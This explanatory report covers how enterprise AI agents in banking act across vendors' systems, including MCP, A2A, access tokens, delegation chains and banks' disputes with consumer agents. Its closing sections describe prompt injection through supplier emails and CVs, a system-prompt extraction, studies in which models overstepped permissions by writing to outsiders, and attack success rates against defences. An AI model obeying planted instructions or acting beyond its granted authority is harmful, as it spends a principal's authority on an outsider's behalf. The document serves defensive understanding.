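# Delegation Across Platforms and Prompt Injection in Regulated Enterprise AI Agents

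## How AI agents act across a company's systems

An enterprise AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools to reach a goal that someone in a company has set. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text that produces new text in response to its input; ChatGPT and Claude are products built on such models. A model by itself can only write, but when a company connects it to a mail system, a customer database or a payment queue, its output can send a message, change a record or move money.

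In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert describes agents as systems that complete tasks "autonomously, without human intervention". He writes for FINRA, the US securities industry's self-regulator for brokerage firms, and lists agents that those firms are trying out. Some answer customers or write and test code. Others investigate suspected fraud, watch trading for manipulation, run back-office workflows or execute trades. His definition is a little too strong, since he notes that several of these agents work under varying degrees of human oversight.

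Companies automated such work long before language models, but a conventional payments program follows steps that a programmer fixed in advance, while an agent chooses its steps as it runs. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) points out that two routes to the same goal may touch different systems and have different effects outside them. In the paper's example, an assistant preparing a report can process the records locally or use a hosted service. Only the second route sends the records to another party, and permission for one route need not cover the other.

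Financial firms have adopted agents quickly. In *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance (2026) found that 52% of the firms it surveyed were adopting them, 29% in pilots and 23% at a more mature stage. Far fewer organisations let agents move money. In a December survey of 1,754 business and government leaders by the consultancy EY (2026), 83% said their organisations use agents for lower-risk internal work such as searching and summarising documents, while 21% let agents initiate financial transactions. When the trade publisher PYMNTS asked large US companies a different question in November, 20% said they would let agents complete tasks, with or without a person's approval.

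### A supplier-payments agent

Paying suppliers is a likely way for a company to join that fifth, because the work is repetitive and mostly consists of comparing documents. Suppose a bank has given this job to an agent. Suppliers email their invoices, and the agent reads them in an online mail service run by vendor A. It checks each invoice against the contract in vendor B's document store, asks an outside agent operated by vendor C to verify the supplier, and then queues the payment in the bank's own payment system.

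The agent processes 200 invoices a day in 10 sessions. A member of the accounts-payable staff starts each session, which is one continuous run over a batch of 20 invoices. The average invoice is for $2,000, so the agent pays out about $40,000 per session and $400,000 on an ordinary day. The bank limits each payment to $10,000 and the daily total to $500,000, so 50 payments of the maximum size would reach the daily limit.

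### One action, from goal to result

The program that runs an agent is its host. In this case the bank operates the host and rents the model from a model vendor. At each step the host sends the model text containing the goal, descriptions of the available tools, and a record of what has happened so far. The model returns either a message to the user or a tool call, a structured request that names one tool and fills in its inputs. The host carries out the call, adds the result to the record, and sends the updated text back to the model.

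*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the same cycle and defines a tool call as any request, made through a model, that causes an outside system to read, write, compute, transmit or otherwise act on information. Fetching an email is therefore a tool call, and a company has to decide who may do it just as it decides who may pay a bill, though a mistake with the email does less harm.

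Suppose an agent must pay every invoice in the morning's batch that matches a contract. The model may begin by writing a plan: read the invoice, compare it with the contract, verify the supplier, queue the payment. The plan is only text, so the model can depart from it at any step. The first call fetches a message from vendor A's mail system, in which a supplier asks for 2,000 dollars and gives a contract number. The message is added to the record, and the model then writes a call for the contract. If vendor B's store has nothing under that number, it returns an error, and the model may search by the supplier's name instead, a step nobody at the bank programmed. Once the price matches, the model sends vendor C's agent a request to verify the supplier, and after a favourable answer it calls the payment tool. At four calls per invoice and no retries, a session of 20 invoices takes 80 calls,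 and a day's 200 invoices take 800.

The model never accesses the payment system directly. It proposes a call, and ordinary software can refuse or hold that call before the host executes it. Surapani and colleagues base their whole analysis on this step. The record the model reads has no such clear separation. It contains both the bank's instruction and the supplier's email as text, and models do not reliably follow only the bank's part. An outsider can exploit this by planting instructions in an email, a technique called prompt injection.

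### Connectors, MCP and A2A

A connector is the link through which an agent reads from or acts in another product. Without a shared standard, a company needs separate code for every pairing of an AI application with a product. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard meant to remove that work. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, introduced it in 2024 (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026, *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols*). The MCP project compares the standard to a USB-C port, a single type of socket that works with many devices.

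An MCP server is a program that offers some of a product's functions as tools. The host asks the server for a list of its tools. Under the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), each entry has a name, a plain-language description and a formal statement of the inputs the tool accepts. The model uses the descriptions to pick a tool, and the host then sends the server a request with the tool's name and inputs. An error, such as a wrongly formatted date, should go back to the model so that it can correct itself and try again. The same process leads the model to search for a missing contract.

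The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification calls tools "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and use them on its own. It recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to deny a call, and it leaves the form of the user interface to whoever builds the application. Adopting MCP therefore does not by itself ensure that anyone at a bank reviews a payment before it goes out.

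MCP also limits what each vendor receives. According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the full conversation stays with the host, and a server gets only what the host passes to it. Vendor A's mail server does not receive the contract unless the model copies part of it into a call to that server. Since July 2026 the protocol has also had no sessions of its own, so a server cannot use the connection to relate one call to the next. To vendor B, a day's work for the bank may look like 200 unrelated document requests, and only the host has the sequence that links an email to a payment.

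The number of tools available to AI agents has grown fast. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 in public MCP repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026. A rising share of these tools take actions rather than only look up information. Connecting a whole company has also become easier. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) puts the company's directory of ready-made connectors at more than 950 MCP servers. An administrator can authorise a connector once for entire groups of employees, who then have access from their first login.

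Vendor C differs from the other counterparts because its service is itself an agent. Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol that lets one agent hand a task to another. Google launched it in April 2025, and its first stable version appeared in March 2026. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) reports in *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* that more than 150 organisations back the protocol and that it already runs in production in financial services and other industries. The foundation now hosts both protocols.

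An exchange under A2A begins with an agent card, a published file that lists what an agent can do, where to reach it and how to prove one's identity to it. The bank's agent reads vendor C's card and sends a task, such as confirming that a company exists and owns a particular bank account. According to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), the task has its own identifier and moves through defined states. It may pause because vendor C's agent needs more information or another credential, and it ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. A completed task produces an artifact, here a verification report.

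A2A treats the agent at the other end as opaque. The bank receives that agent's card, the task's states and the report, but not the agent's tools, memory, model or plan. The protocol therefore does not show which registers vendor C consulted or whether a fourth company did part of the checking. The A2A project recommends using MCP for tools and A2A for agents, and many systems will use both, since vendor C's agent needs tools of its own.

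The bank's payment run thus passes through programs under five different managements:

| Part | Who runs it | How the bank's host reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Host, which runs the agent and keeps the record | The bank | – |
| Language model | Model vendor | The vendor's online service |
| Mail system with the invoices | Vendor A | MCP |
| Document store with the contracts | Vendor B | MCP |
| Supplier-verification agent | Vendor C | A2A |
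| Payment system | The bank | MCP, through a server inside the bank |

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that 63% of the financial firms in its survey run internal workflows on models from outside providers. A provider that also hosts the model receives the text of the invoices and contracts at every step, so it belongs on any list of companies that handle the bank's data, even though it performs none of the four actions.

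### Access tokens

Each of these services needs a basis for accepting requests from the bank's agent and refusing a stranger's. The usual basis is an access token, a digital credential that lets its holder call a service within stated limits. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (2024) is a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. In it, the token replaces the owner's password and carries attributes such as a lifetime and a scope, which defines what the holder may do and to which resources. An authorization server decides on requests for access and issues the token. The token works like a hotel key card, which opens certain doors until a certain hour and, in the simplest systems, opens them for whoever is carrying it.

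The bank's host would hold several tokens. One might let it read the invoices mailbox but not send mail, another let it read the contracts folder, and a third let it queue payments. The host attaches the right token to each request, and the model does not need to receive any of them. An MCP server can also tailor its list of tools to the token, so an agent with read-only access never gets a description of the delete tool.

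Surapani and colleagues observe that the person who asked for the task, the agent that chose the action, the software that holds the credential and the service that receives the request may all be distinct. A valid token shows the payment system that the host may queue payments, but not that the clerk who started the session wanted this supplier paid. Zhou and Zhang add that permission at one boundary does not carry over to the next. The agent's right to read a contract in vendor B's store, for example, does not include a right to send the contract to vendor C. The problem of delegation is how a person's authority passes down such a line of systems and how much of it should survive each step.

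### What regulation adds

A regulated company must be able to explain to others why its agent paid a false invoice. Banks and brokers work under rules that an outside authority sets and can enforce. Broadly, these rules require them to limit who may act in their name, supervise those who do, and be able to reconstruct what happened. In a manual accounts department, one clerk enters a payment, a colleague approves it, and the ledger records both names. Ruppert reminds brokerage firms that FINRA's rules are technology-neutral and still apply when an AI system does the work.

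An agent makes each of those duties harder to fulfil. Job descriptions and people's sense of what their job includes limit what staff do, whereas an agent can make any call that its tools and tokens allow. Ruppert is concerned that agents may go beyond what the user intended. Supervision is also harder because no manager will read 800 tool calls a day, and Ruppert warns that agents may lack the transparency and predictability that established supervisory practice assumes.

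Regulators, financial firms and AI vendors differ on who should be responsible when something goes wrong. In the Cambridge survey, 38% of regulators put primary responsibility on the regulated institution, which was their most common answer. Only 18% of financial firms and 16% of AI vendors agreed, and both groups most often preferred to decide case by case. A bank that expects its vendors to share the blame may find that its supervisor disagrees.

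Spreading the work across companies makes it especially hard to reconstruct what happened. An article from the technical publisher O'Reilly describes the requirement as being able to answer "who did what and why" for any consequential action, and argues that the trail breaks up when several agents and services take part. In the bank's case, vendor A's log would show the reading of the invoice, vendor B's the contract lookup, vendor C's the verification, and the bank's own the payment. Only the host's record contains all the text that led the model from one step to the next. If the bank has not kept that record, it can show an examiner that $2,000 went out, and when, but not what the agent had read before it asked for the payment.

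## Delegated authority and delegation chains

When the bank's agent queues a $2,000 payment, it acts within the authority it received from the clerk who started the session. The clerk received her authority from the bank, which allowed its accounts-payable staff to prepare payments. This is delegation, in which one party passes part of its authority to another, who acts under its own name on the first party's behalf.

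Jones, Nadalin and colleagues distinguish delegation from impersonation in *RFC 8693*, an internet standard for exchanging one access token for another. In delegation, the acting party keeps its own identity, and everyone involved understands that it represents someone else. In impersonation, the receiving service cannot distinguish the acting party from the person it represents. Impersonation need not involve deceit, since a company can deliberately issue an impersonation token and limit its scope, lifetime or number of uses.

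The difference would show up in the payment system's log. If the clerk delegates, the entry can name the payments agent and record that it acted for her. If the agent impersonates her, the entry names only her, as though she had typed in the payment herself. The entry looks the same if she has told the agent her password, but in that case the bank has issued the agent no credential. The agent has all her rights for as long as the password works, and the bank can shut it out only by changing her login.

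An agent can also have its own account. If it reconciles a bank's ledgers every night on standing orders, for example, the log records the agent's name but no person's. Jones and colleagues use neither term for a party acting on its own behalf, though a software agent's authority still comes from the firm that opened the account.

In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) borrow their account of delegation from contract law, where a delegator assigns a duty, a delegate performs it, and an obligee is entitled to the performance. They take from it the idea that delegation has terms. For example, an employee might let an agent read her mailbox only while it runs inside the company's network, and the permission would lapse if it ran elsewhere. They also want every agent to have an identity distinct from its user's and to act only under a user's delegation. The second requirement would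 rule out the nightly reconciliation agent unless the bank named a person as its delegator.

Their other requirement is attenuation, the rule that each hand-over may narrow authority but never widen it. If the clerk may prepare payments of up to $5,000, an agent working for her should have a limit of $5,000 or less, even though the payment system accepts up to $10,000.

### The principal hierarchy and the two graphs

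A principal is a person, organisation, agent or service whose authority counts when a system decides whether to allow an action. Surapani and colleagues arrange the principals behind an agent's action in five layers, from the top down: the person whose request starts the work, the firm that deploys the agent, the main agent, any sub-agents it gives part of the task, and the tools that carry out the result. In the payments example, these are the clerk, the bank, the payments agent, vendor C's verification agent (the nearest thing to a sub-agent), and the mail, contract and payment systems.

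A request has to satisfy every upper layer. The clerk may ask for something that bank policy forbids, and the bank may have connected a tool that she has no right to use. The agent's proper authority is therefore the overlap between what she may do and what the bank allows its agent to do. Real systems are more complex than a chain of five steps, because an agent can split a task among several helpers and combine their results.

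The hierarchy covers who holds authority and who passed it to whom, which Surapani and colleagues draw as a delegation graph. They also draw an information graph, which traces where each piece of content came from and where it can flow. A supplier who emails an invoice does not appear in the delegation graph, because nobody at the bank gave the supplier authority over the bank's money, but the supplier's email is a direct ancestor of the payment in the information graph.

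Similarly, Vendor C has no authority to pay anyone, but a favourable report from its agent leads to a payment. The mail system belongs in both graphs because the agent needs permission to open it and also reads whatever outsiders have sent there. An ordinary permission check uses only the delegation graph, so it can confirm that the agent may queue payments without detecting that an outsider suggested this one.

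### The confused deputy

Security engineers encountered this problem long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept its compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, in a system directory. The company gave the compiler permission to write files in that directory so it could record which language features people used. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output.

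One user gave the compiler the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user did not have permission to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's permission. The debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy traces the fault to the compiler's "authority stemming from two sources". The compiler held the user's authority over the user's files and the company's authority over the system directory, and it could not specify which one it was using for a given write. Tymshare added a command for choosing between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant the right to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without one for the billing file could not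 make the compiler write to it.

He also points out that the code for writing debugging output was correct when written and became wrong when the company gave the compiler an additional permission. The same can happen to an agent whose code nobody has changed. An assistant that only reads and summarises invoices is fairly safe, but if it is connected to the payment tool, a misleading invoice could lead it to make an improper payment.

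Surapani and colleagues identify three complications that agents add to Hardy's problem. A model's choices are probabilistic, the authority behind them is spread over several parties, and the improper request can arrive inside a document or email. Hardy's user had to run the compiler, but someone who emails the invoices mailbox need not be a user of the bank's systems.

### The payment chain, hop by hop

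The limits of the clerk's authority become less clear at the first hand-over. She tells the agent to pay every invoice in the morning's batch that matches a contract, which covers 20 invoices totaling about $40,000. The token that the host presents to the payment system allows payments of up to $10,000 each and $500,000 a day, 12.5 times the total of those invoices. The requirement that invoices match a contract appears only in the text that the model reads.

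The next hand-over takes the request out of the bank. Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, defines a trust domain as a security boundary managed by a single identity provider, the service that verifies who each user is. The bank's provider can verify the clerk's identity inside the bank, but vendor A has its own arrangements for identifying users. If an administrator connected the mailbox once for the whole department, vendor A receives requests from the bank's host and may never learn which clerk started them.

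Vendor B cannot see the purpose of the agent's access. The clerk needs the contracts of the suppliers in her batch, but the token gives access to the whole contracts folder. Surapani and colleagues note that a scope such as permission to read files does not specify the task, the relevant documents or when the work ends. Vendor B therefore cannot tell an agent checking a price from one copying the entire folder, except perhaps by how much it reads.

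Vendor C receives a task instead of a token for the bank's systems. The bank sends a supplier's name and account details, and vendor C's agent looks them up with its own credentials. The bank may have limited the use of the details to this check, either in a contract or in the text of the request, but neither stops the agent from sending them on. According to Kolhe, limits such as "read-only" or a maximum of two hand-overs are rarely kept when a task moves to another domain. A fourth company working for vendor C would deal only with vendor C and might have no record that the bank or the clerk was involved.

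The last call returns to the bank's own payment system, where the clerk's identity and limits are available again. The system can use them only if the host sends her identity with the payment, not just its own token.

Delegated authority is harder to revoke than to grant. If the clerk cancels the batch halfway through, the bank can stop its host and cancel the tokens it issued, but a lookup that vendor C has already passed to another company may continue. The token standard does not solve this problem. Jones and colleagues describe an exchange as a one-time event that does not tightly link the old token to the new one, so cancelling the old one does not cancel the new one unless someone has built a system to do that.

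Kolhe's example is the 2025 breach of Drift, Salesloft's sales chat agent. Attackers obtained tokens that more than 700 organisations had given Drift for access to their customer records, and used them for about ten days in August. Drift revoked its credentials on 20 August, but Cloudflare, one of the affected companies, learned of the breach only on 23 August. The delay is better evidence of slow notice between organisations than of tokens that kept working after they were revoked. Kolhe also works for Okta, which sells identity software. His underlying observation still holds, since each organisation had checked Drift's tokens alone and had no standard channel for receiving warnings.

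Engineers are working on token formats that would carry the whole delegation chain. The draft standard *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) finds that the building blocks exist but that the specifications have no consistent way to represent one party acting for another across organisations.

### A customer's bank password

These definitions are harder to apply when the person delegating is outside the firm. Suppose a bank's retail customer gives a personal AI agent her online banking password and asks it to pay her electricity bill. She has delegated the task in the everyday sense, but the bank receives a login that looks exactly like hers, so to the bank this is impersonation.

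The classification should follow the bank's view, because the bank has to permit or refuse the payment. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) describes the consequences. The agent has all the customer's permissions, even if she meant to delegate only one bill. It has no limits of its own and leaves no separate audit trail. Sharing credentials also defeats multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity beyond the password.

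A banking industry source in Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* cautioned that banks cannot automatically call such a login "unauthorised" when the account holder shared the password voluntarily.

### One service account for every user

The opposite fault arises when the receiving system has the agent's identity but not the user's. Suppose the bank buys an assistant that answers employees' questions about contracts. The vendor connects it to the contract store through a single service account (an account for software instead of a person) that can open every document. When a junior employee asks what the finance director earns, the store checks the service account's permissions, not the employee's, and returns the director's employment contract.

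Although the assistant acts under its own name on the employee's behalf, as in delegation, her authority plays no part in the access decision. The assistant uses authority that the bank granted to the vendor, and every employee can use that authority by asking a question. This is the same confused deputy problem as in Hardy's compiler, and it can occur without an attacker. The vendor can filter out what each employee should not read, but the bank then depends on the vendor's software to apply the bank's access rules correctly. The store's log will list the assistant as the requester every time.

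### When the customer consents and the platform refuses

A customer can pass on only the authority she has, and her authority over an account or a shop login is subject to the provider's terms. The five-layer hierarchy handles this poorly because it includes the firm that deploys the agent but treats a bank or shop that never agreed to deal with the agent only as a tool at the bottom.

In October 2026 several large US financial firms told customers that outside agents could not act in their accounts. The immediate trigger, by National Law Review's account, was Meta's launch of Muse, a personal AI assistant, some weeks earlier. The firms took different approaches:

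| Firm | Outside agents in customer accounts | What remains available |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Blocks agents that log in with a customer's credentials | Read-only data through open banking providers such as Plaid |
| Citigroup | Does not permit them to log in or transact | Limited read-only access through certain providers |
| Charles Schwab | Blocks unauthorised agents | Is developing connections that can read balances but not move money |
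| Bank of America | Restricts access and wants a person to authorise money leaving an account | Reading of balances through authorised connectors |
| Morgan Stanley | Blocks third-party agents | No agent access announced |
| Wells Fargo | Allows them at the customer's own risk, under terms effective 24 November | May limit or end an agent's access at any time |

Open banking providers are intermediaries that fetch account data with the customer's permission. According to The Paypers (2026), an agent can still read a JPMorgan customer's balance when Plaid or another connector holds the credentials, but it cannot send money or pay bills, and the bank has given no date for allowing that. Schwab plans to use MCP for its read-only connections. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* notes that the read-only limit comes from the permissions Schwab applies, not from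 MCP.

There is little evidence of harm so far, and the banks are acting mainly on what they expect. Axios, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that some agents appeared to go beyond their users' instructions and that some had telephoned bank call centres. But IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* notes that the reports do not establish widespread unauthorised transfers or customer losses. Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, said blocked attempts numbered in the tens and twenties a week, and Morgan Stanley said it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms.

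Banks have also begun to settle who pays if something goes wrong. Under JPMorgan's updated agreement, effective in January 2027, a customer who gives an agent access authorises everything the agent does, and the bank treats the agent's instructions as her own. Wells Fargo treats every transaction an agent starts as authorised by the customer and disclaims any duty to monitor. On the face of these terms, a customer who asked an agent only to review her spending could be responsible for a transfer it made by mistake, though other law may limit such clauses. According to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money*, Bank of America is instead writing liability rules with agent developers.

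### Amazon and Perplexity

The same conflict first reached US courts in a case about shopping. Perplexity, an AI company, makes the Comet browser, whose assistant can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. In a letter demanding that Perplexity stop, Amazon (2025) accused it of deliberately evading Amazon's efforts to identify the agent and of putting customers' data at risk. Amazon sued in November 2025. In March 2026 a federal judge in California barred the assistant from Amazon's site, but the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) reports that stays during the appeal kept the order from ever taking effect.

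On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, set the order aside. Amazon had relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law of 1986, and on its Californian counterpart. Both laws depend on who "accessed" a computer. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains why the judges found that the user had accessed Amazon's computers. The assistant takes screenshots on the user's machine and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers return navigation instructions. Only the user's computer communicates with Amazon.

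The court called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". On that view the user has nobody to delegate to, whereas the engineers' definition makes the agent a principal with its own identity. The two need not conflict, because the judges ruled only on the meaning of "access" in these statutes. They left contract and tort claims open and indicated that they might reach a different answer for an agent with greater autonomy, or one whose maker's servers contact the website directly.

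The ruling may also have moved the risk to users. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes it as a better precedent than the one it replaced. In comments on the same post, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks how the ruling affects Perplexity's customers, since a footnote preserves Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms of service.

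Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider, but the ruling stayed in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then turned to contract law. It filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, and it blocked Meta's assistant, Muse, from its store after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the assistant (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). On 1 December the trial judge dismissed parts of the amended suit but let claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026). No court order now bars Perplexity's assistant from Amazon's site.

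### Who may appoint an agent

The platforms' best argument is about disclosure, because a shop or bank that cannot recognise an agent cannot give it tighter limits, investigate its mistakes or block it without blocking the customer. Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' credentials, though Meta replies that Muse cannot see passwords. Amazon's spokesperson also argues that service providers should be free to refuse shopping agents, just as restaurants should be free to stay off food delivery apps.

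On the other side, Perplexity defends users' right "to choose whatever AI they want". The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, argued in court that the user operates the tool and Perplexity does not access Amazon's servers. Goldman worries that if every site can forbid agents by contract, people will have to check each site's terms or risk legal trouble over ordinary errands. He also doubts the opposite rule, because Amazon had made its refusal clear and site operators need some power to keep attackers out.

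Platforms have a commercial interest in restricting agents, which complicates their case. Agents could move household money from checking accounts that pay about 0.1% to alternatives that pay 3.3% to 5%, and National Law Review cites an estimate that this might cost banks $47 billion a year. JPMorgan is testing Smart Cash, its own tool for moving customers' funds to earn more. Perplexity says Amazon objects to agents because they do not look at advertisements.

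Read-only access also rules out much of what people want an agent to do. Bloomberg's *JPMorgan's Clampdown on Data Puts Silicon Valley Apps on Alert* describes an earlier round of this dispute, in which an app called Cushion logged in to customers' accounts, disputed fees with a chatbot and won back almost $1 million. One large bank urged Cushion to go through an approved intermediary, but its founder feared that the app could then no longer dispute fees.

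Banks have good reason to refuse shared passwords, even from a well-behaved agent. They have much less reason to refuse an agent that identifies itself, has narrow permissions and can be cut off without cutting off the customer, and commercial motives play a larger part in such refusals. Few agents yet meet these conditions. Meta says it is developing a protocol called Poppy to signal when a personal agent is acting for a customer. Poppy would identify the agent but would not require anyone to accept it.

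US regulators may settle part of the question. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's 2024 open banking rule would have required banks to share account data with third parties whom a customer authorises, but a federal court blocked its enforcement. In August 2026 the bureau sent a revised proposal to the White House for review. One undecided point is who counts as a customer's authorised representative. The 2024 rule concerned data, so even a broad definition might let an agent read an account but not pay a bill.

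## Prompt injection as a misuse of delegated authority

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions from someone with no authority to give them. It can affect even an agent that a bank has properly appointed, with its own identity and narrow permissions. For example, a payments agent might receive a clerk's instruction through the bank's own systems and a supplier's email through the mailbox. If the model obeys an instruction in that email, the agent uses the clerk's authority on the supplier's behalf.

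Surapani and colleagues classify prompt injection as a way to bypass authorization. In their five-layer hierarchy, the agent follows injected content from the bottom layer, the tools, using the authority of the person at the top. The payment system accepts the resulting request because the token is valid and the amount is under the limit.

In a direct injection, the attacker types the injected text into the system. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* recounts how Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, got Microsoft's Bing Chat to disclose its instructions. In an indirect injection, the attacker has no access to the system and plants the text in something the system will read later. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C (2025), a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains an order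 to approve the application, which a recruiter's scoring system then follows.

Direct injection is dangerous mainly when the system has more authority than the person typing, as with the contract assistant that uses a single service account. Indirect injection is a greater risk for a payments agent, because anyone can email the invoices mailbox.

### Jailbreaks, software exploits and mistakes

A jailbreak breaks a different rule from prompt injection. The user persuades the model to produce something its maker forbids for everyone, such as help with a weapon. An injected payment may be the kind the agent makes every day, and is wrong only because of who requested it.

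An ordinary software exploit takes advantage of a fault in code. For example, a malformed invoice file might crash the bank's document reader and let an outsider run a program there. That attack doesn't depend on a language model, and it stops working once a programmer fixes the fault. Prompt injection needs no such fault, so it can succeed even when the host, the connector and the payment system all work as designed.

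Agents also exceed their authority when nobody is attacking them. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, built 100 scenarios in which a colleague sends an agent two requests in one email thread. The agent has permission for one, such as updating a tracker, but not for the other, which requires writing to someone outside the company. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote to the outsider in 6 scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34 and GPT-5.2 in 65. When the person in charge added that outside messages needed approval, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 stopped, but GPT-5.2 still wrote to the outsider 12% of the time. An investigator with only the payment log could not tell this kind of mistake from an injection.

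Plain fraud is harder to separate from injection. An invoice for goods that never arrived might fool a clerk as easily as an agent, and nobody would call the clerk's error an injection. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and adds that the head of department has approved it. The request is normal for such an email, and the only possible problem is that the approval may never have happened.

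Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian would therefore widen the definition of prompt injection. They draw on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which judges whether information flows properly by the norms of its setting: who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, and under what conditions it may pass. They apply the same five questions to an agent's actions and treat an injection as a false answer to one of them, such as an outsider's email that passes off a request as the user's own. The wider definition blurs the line between injection and fraud, but it explains why a filter that looks for commands will miss a false statement of fact.

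### Why a model has no dependable mark between instruction and content

A language model receives its input as one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next token. The bank's instruction and the supplier's email both become part of that sequence. The host can put labels around the email, and the model's maker can train it to give labelled text less weight. But the labels are also tokens, and the model's response to them is learned. Nothing in the model's architecture prevents a labelled sentence from changing what it does next.

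Many security engineers see a resemblance between prompt injection and SQL injection, and David C thinks it misleads them. SQL is the standard language for querying databases. In an SQL injection, an attack nearly 30 years old, a visitor enters a fragment of SQL into a web form, the website pastes it into its own query, and the database runs the fragment as a command. The remedy is the parameterised query, in which the programmer sends the command with a placeholder and supplies the visitor's entry separately. The database engine will not execute the entry, however it is worded.

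This works because a database engine already distinguishes commands from values. David C objects to the analogy because a language model has no such distinction to enforce, since "there is only ever 'next token'". Defences such as detecting suspicious text, training models to rank instructions above data, and marking which text is data all try to add the distinction to a technology that lacks it. He calls a model an "inherently confusable deputy". Tymshare could repair its compiler by changing how it received authority, but he argues that the confusion in a model will remain as a risk to manage. He also warns against products that promise to "stop" injection, and says that a language model may be a poor choice for a system whose owners cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

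The evidence on the individual defences broadly supports his view. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of agent failures, concludes that training models to rank trusted instructions higher reduces the risk without eliminating it, and notes that researchers tested the method mostly on models answering single prompts, not on deployed agents. Processing outside content in a separate context works better, but it makes it harder for an agent to combine what it has learnt from different sources, which is much of what people want an agent for.

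Even a perfect mark would leave a difficulty, because the payments agent's job is to do what suppliers' emails ask, within limits, so it cannot ignore the requests in them. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested two of Meta's injection detectors on 8,400 emails, in pairs that differed by a single clause. One email in each pair claimed an authority the user had not granted, and the other made a neutral request. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect, the detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59. The result is unsurprising, since a program that reads only the email cannot determine what the user has allowed.

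They also found that training a model against injection can backfire. When the user had authorised only reading, an open model from Meta replied to about half the emails. A version with extra training to resist injection replied to 85% to 88% of them. Both versions are now old, and one pair of models is not enough evidence to reject the method. But the extra training taught the model to ignore text with a certain appearance, which these emails lacked.

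### How well current models resist

Developers measure resistance to prompt injection as an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent does what the planted text asks. The rate means little unless readers also know how many attempts the attacker had, whether the attacker could adapt to the target, and whether safeguards outside the model were running. An adaptive attacker changes approach after seeing what fails, while fixed attacks are drawn from a set collected earlier.

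The difference between fixed and adaptive attacks became embarrassingly clear in 2025, when *The attacker moves second* (Nasr et al.) reported breaking 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. Developers now use harder tests, and their newer models do much better than those of 2025.

The best public comparison came from a red-teaming competition, in which outsiders try to break a system with its owner's permission. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) describe 41 scenarios they designed with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies. The agent uses tools in fields such as finance and health care in 18 scenarios, works on code in 15, and operates a screen in the other 8. An agent sorting email might, for example, mark a message about an important contract deadline as read, so the user misses it.

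Gray Swan, the security company that runs these competitions, has since turned them into a benchmark of 37 scenarios and 1,804 fixed attacks, chosen because they worked on several models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the document of test results released with the model in September, reports that an attacker succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% of the time with 15. With 15 attempts, the success rate was 4.8% against Claude Opus 5, 9.2% against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% against most of the others. Anthropic published this comparison, which favors its own models, but Gray Swan ran the tests, and the Claude models ran without their special protections against injection.

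The same document also reports much harsher tests of Fable 5.1:

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attacker | Attempts per scenario | Success without injection safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Adaptive, earlier version | 200 | 9.26% of attempts; 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05%; 18 of 40 |
| Coding | Adaptive, stronger version | 200 | 56.87%; 38 of 40 | 12.80%; 36 of 40 |
| Operating a screen | Adaptive | 200 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 |
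| Using a web browser | Fixed, developed against an older Claude model | 10 | 2.64%; 10 of 110 | 0%; 0 of 110 |

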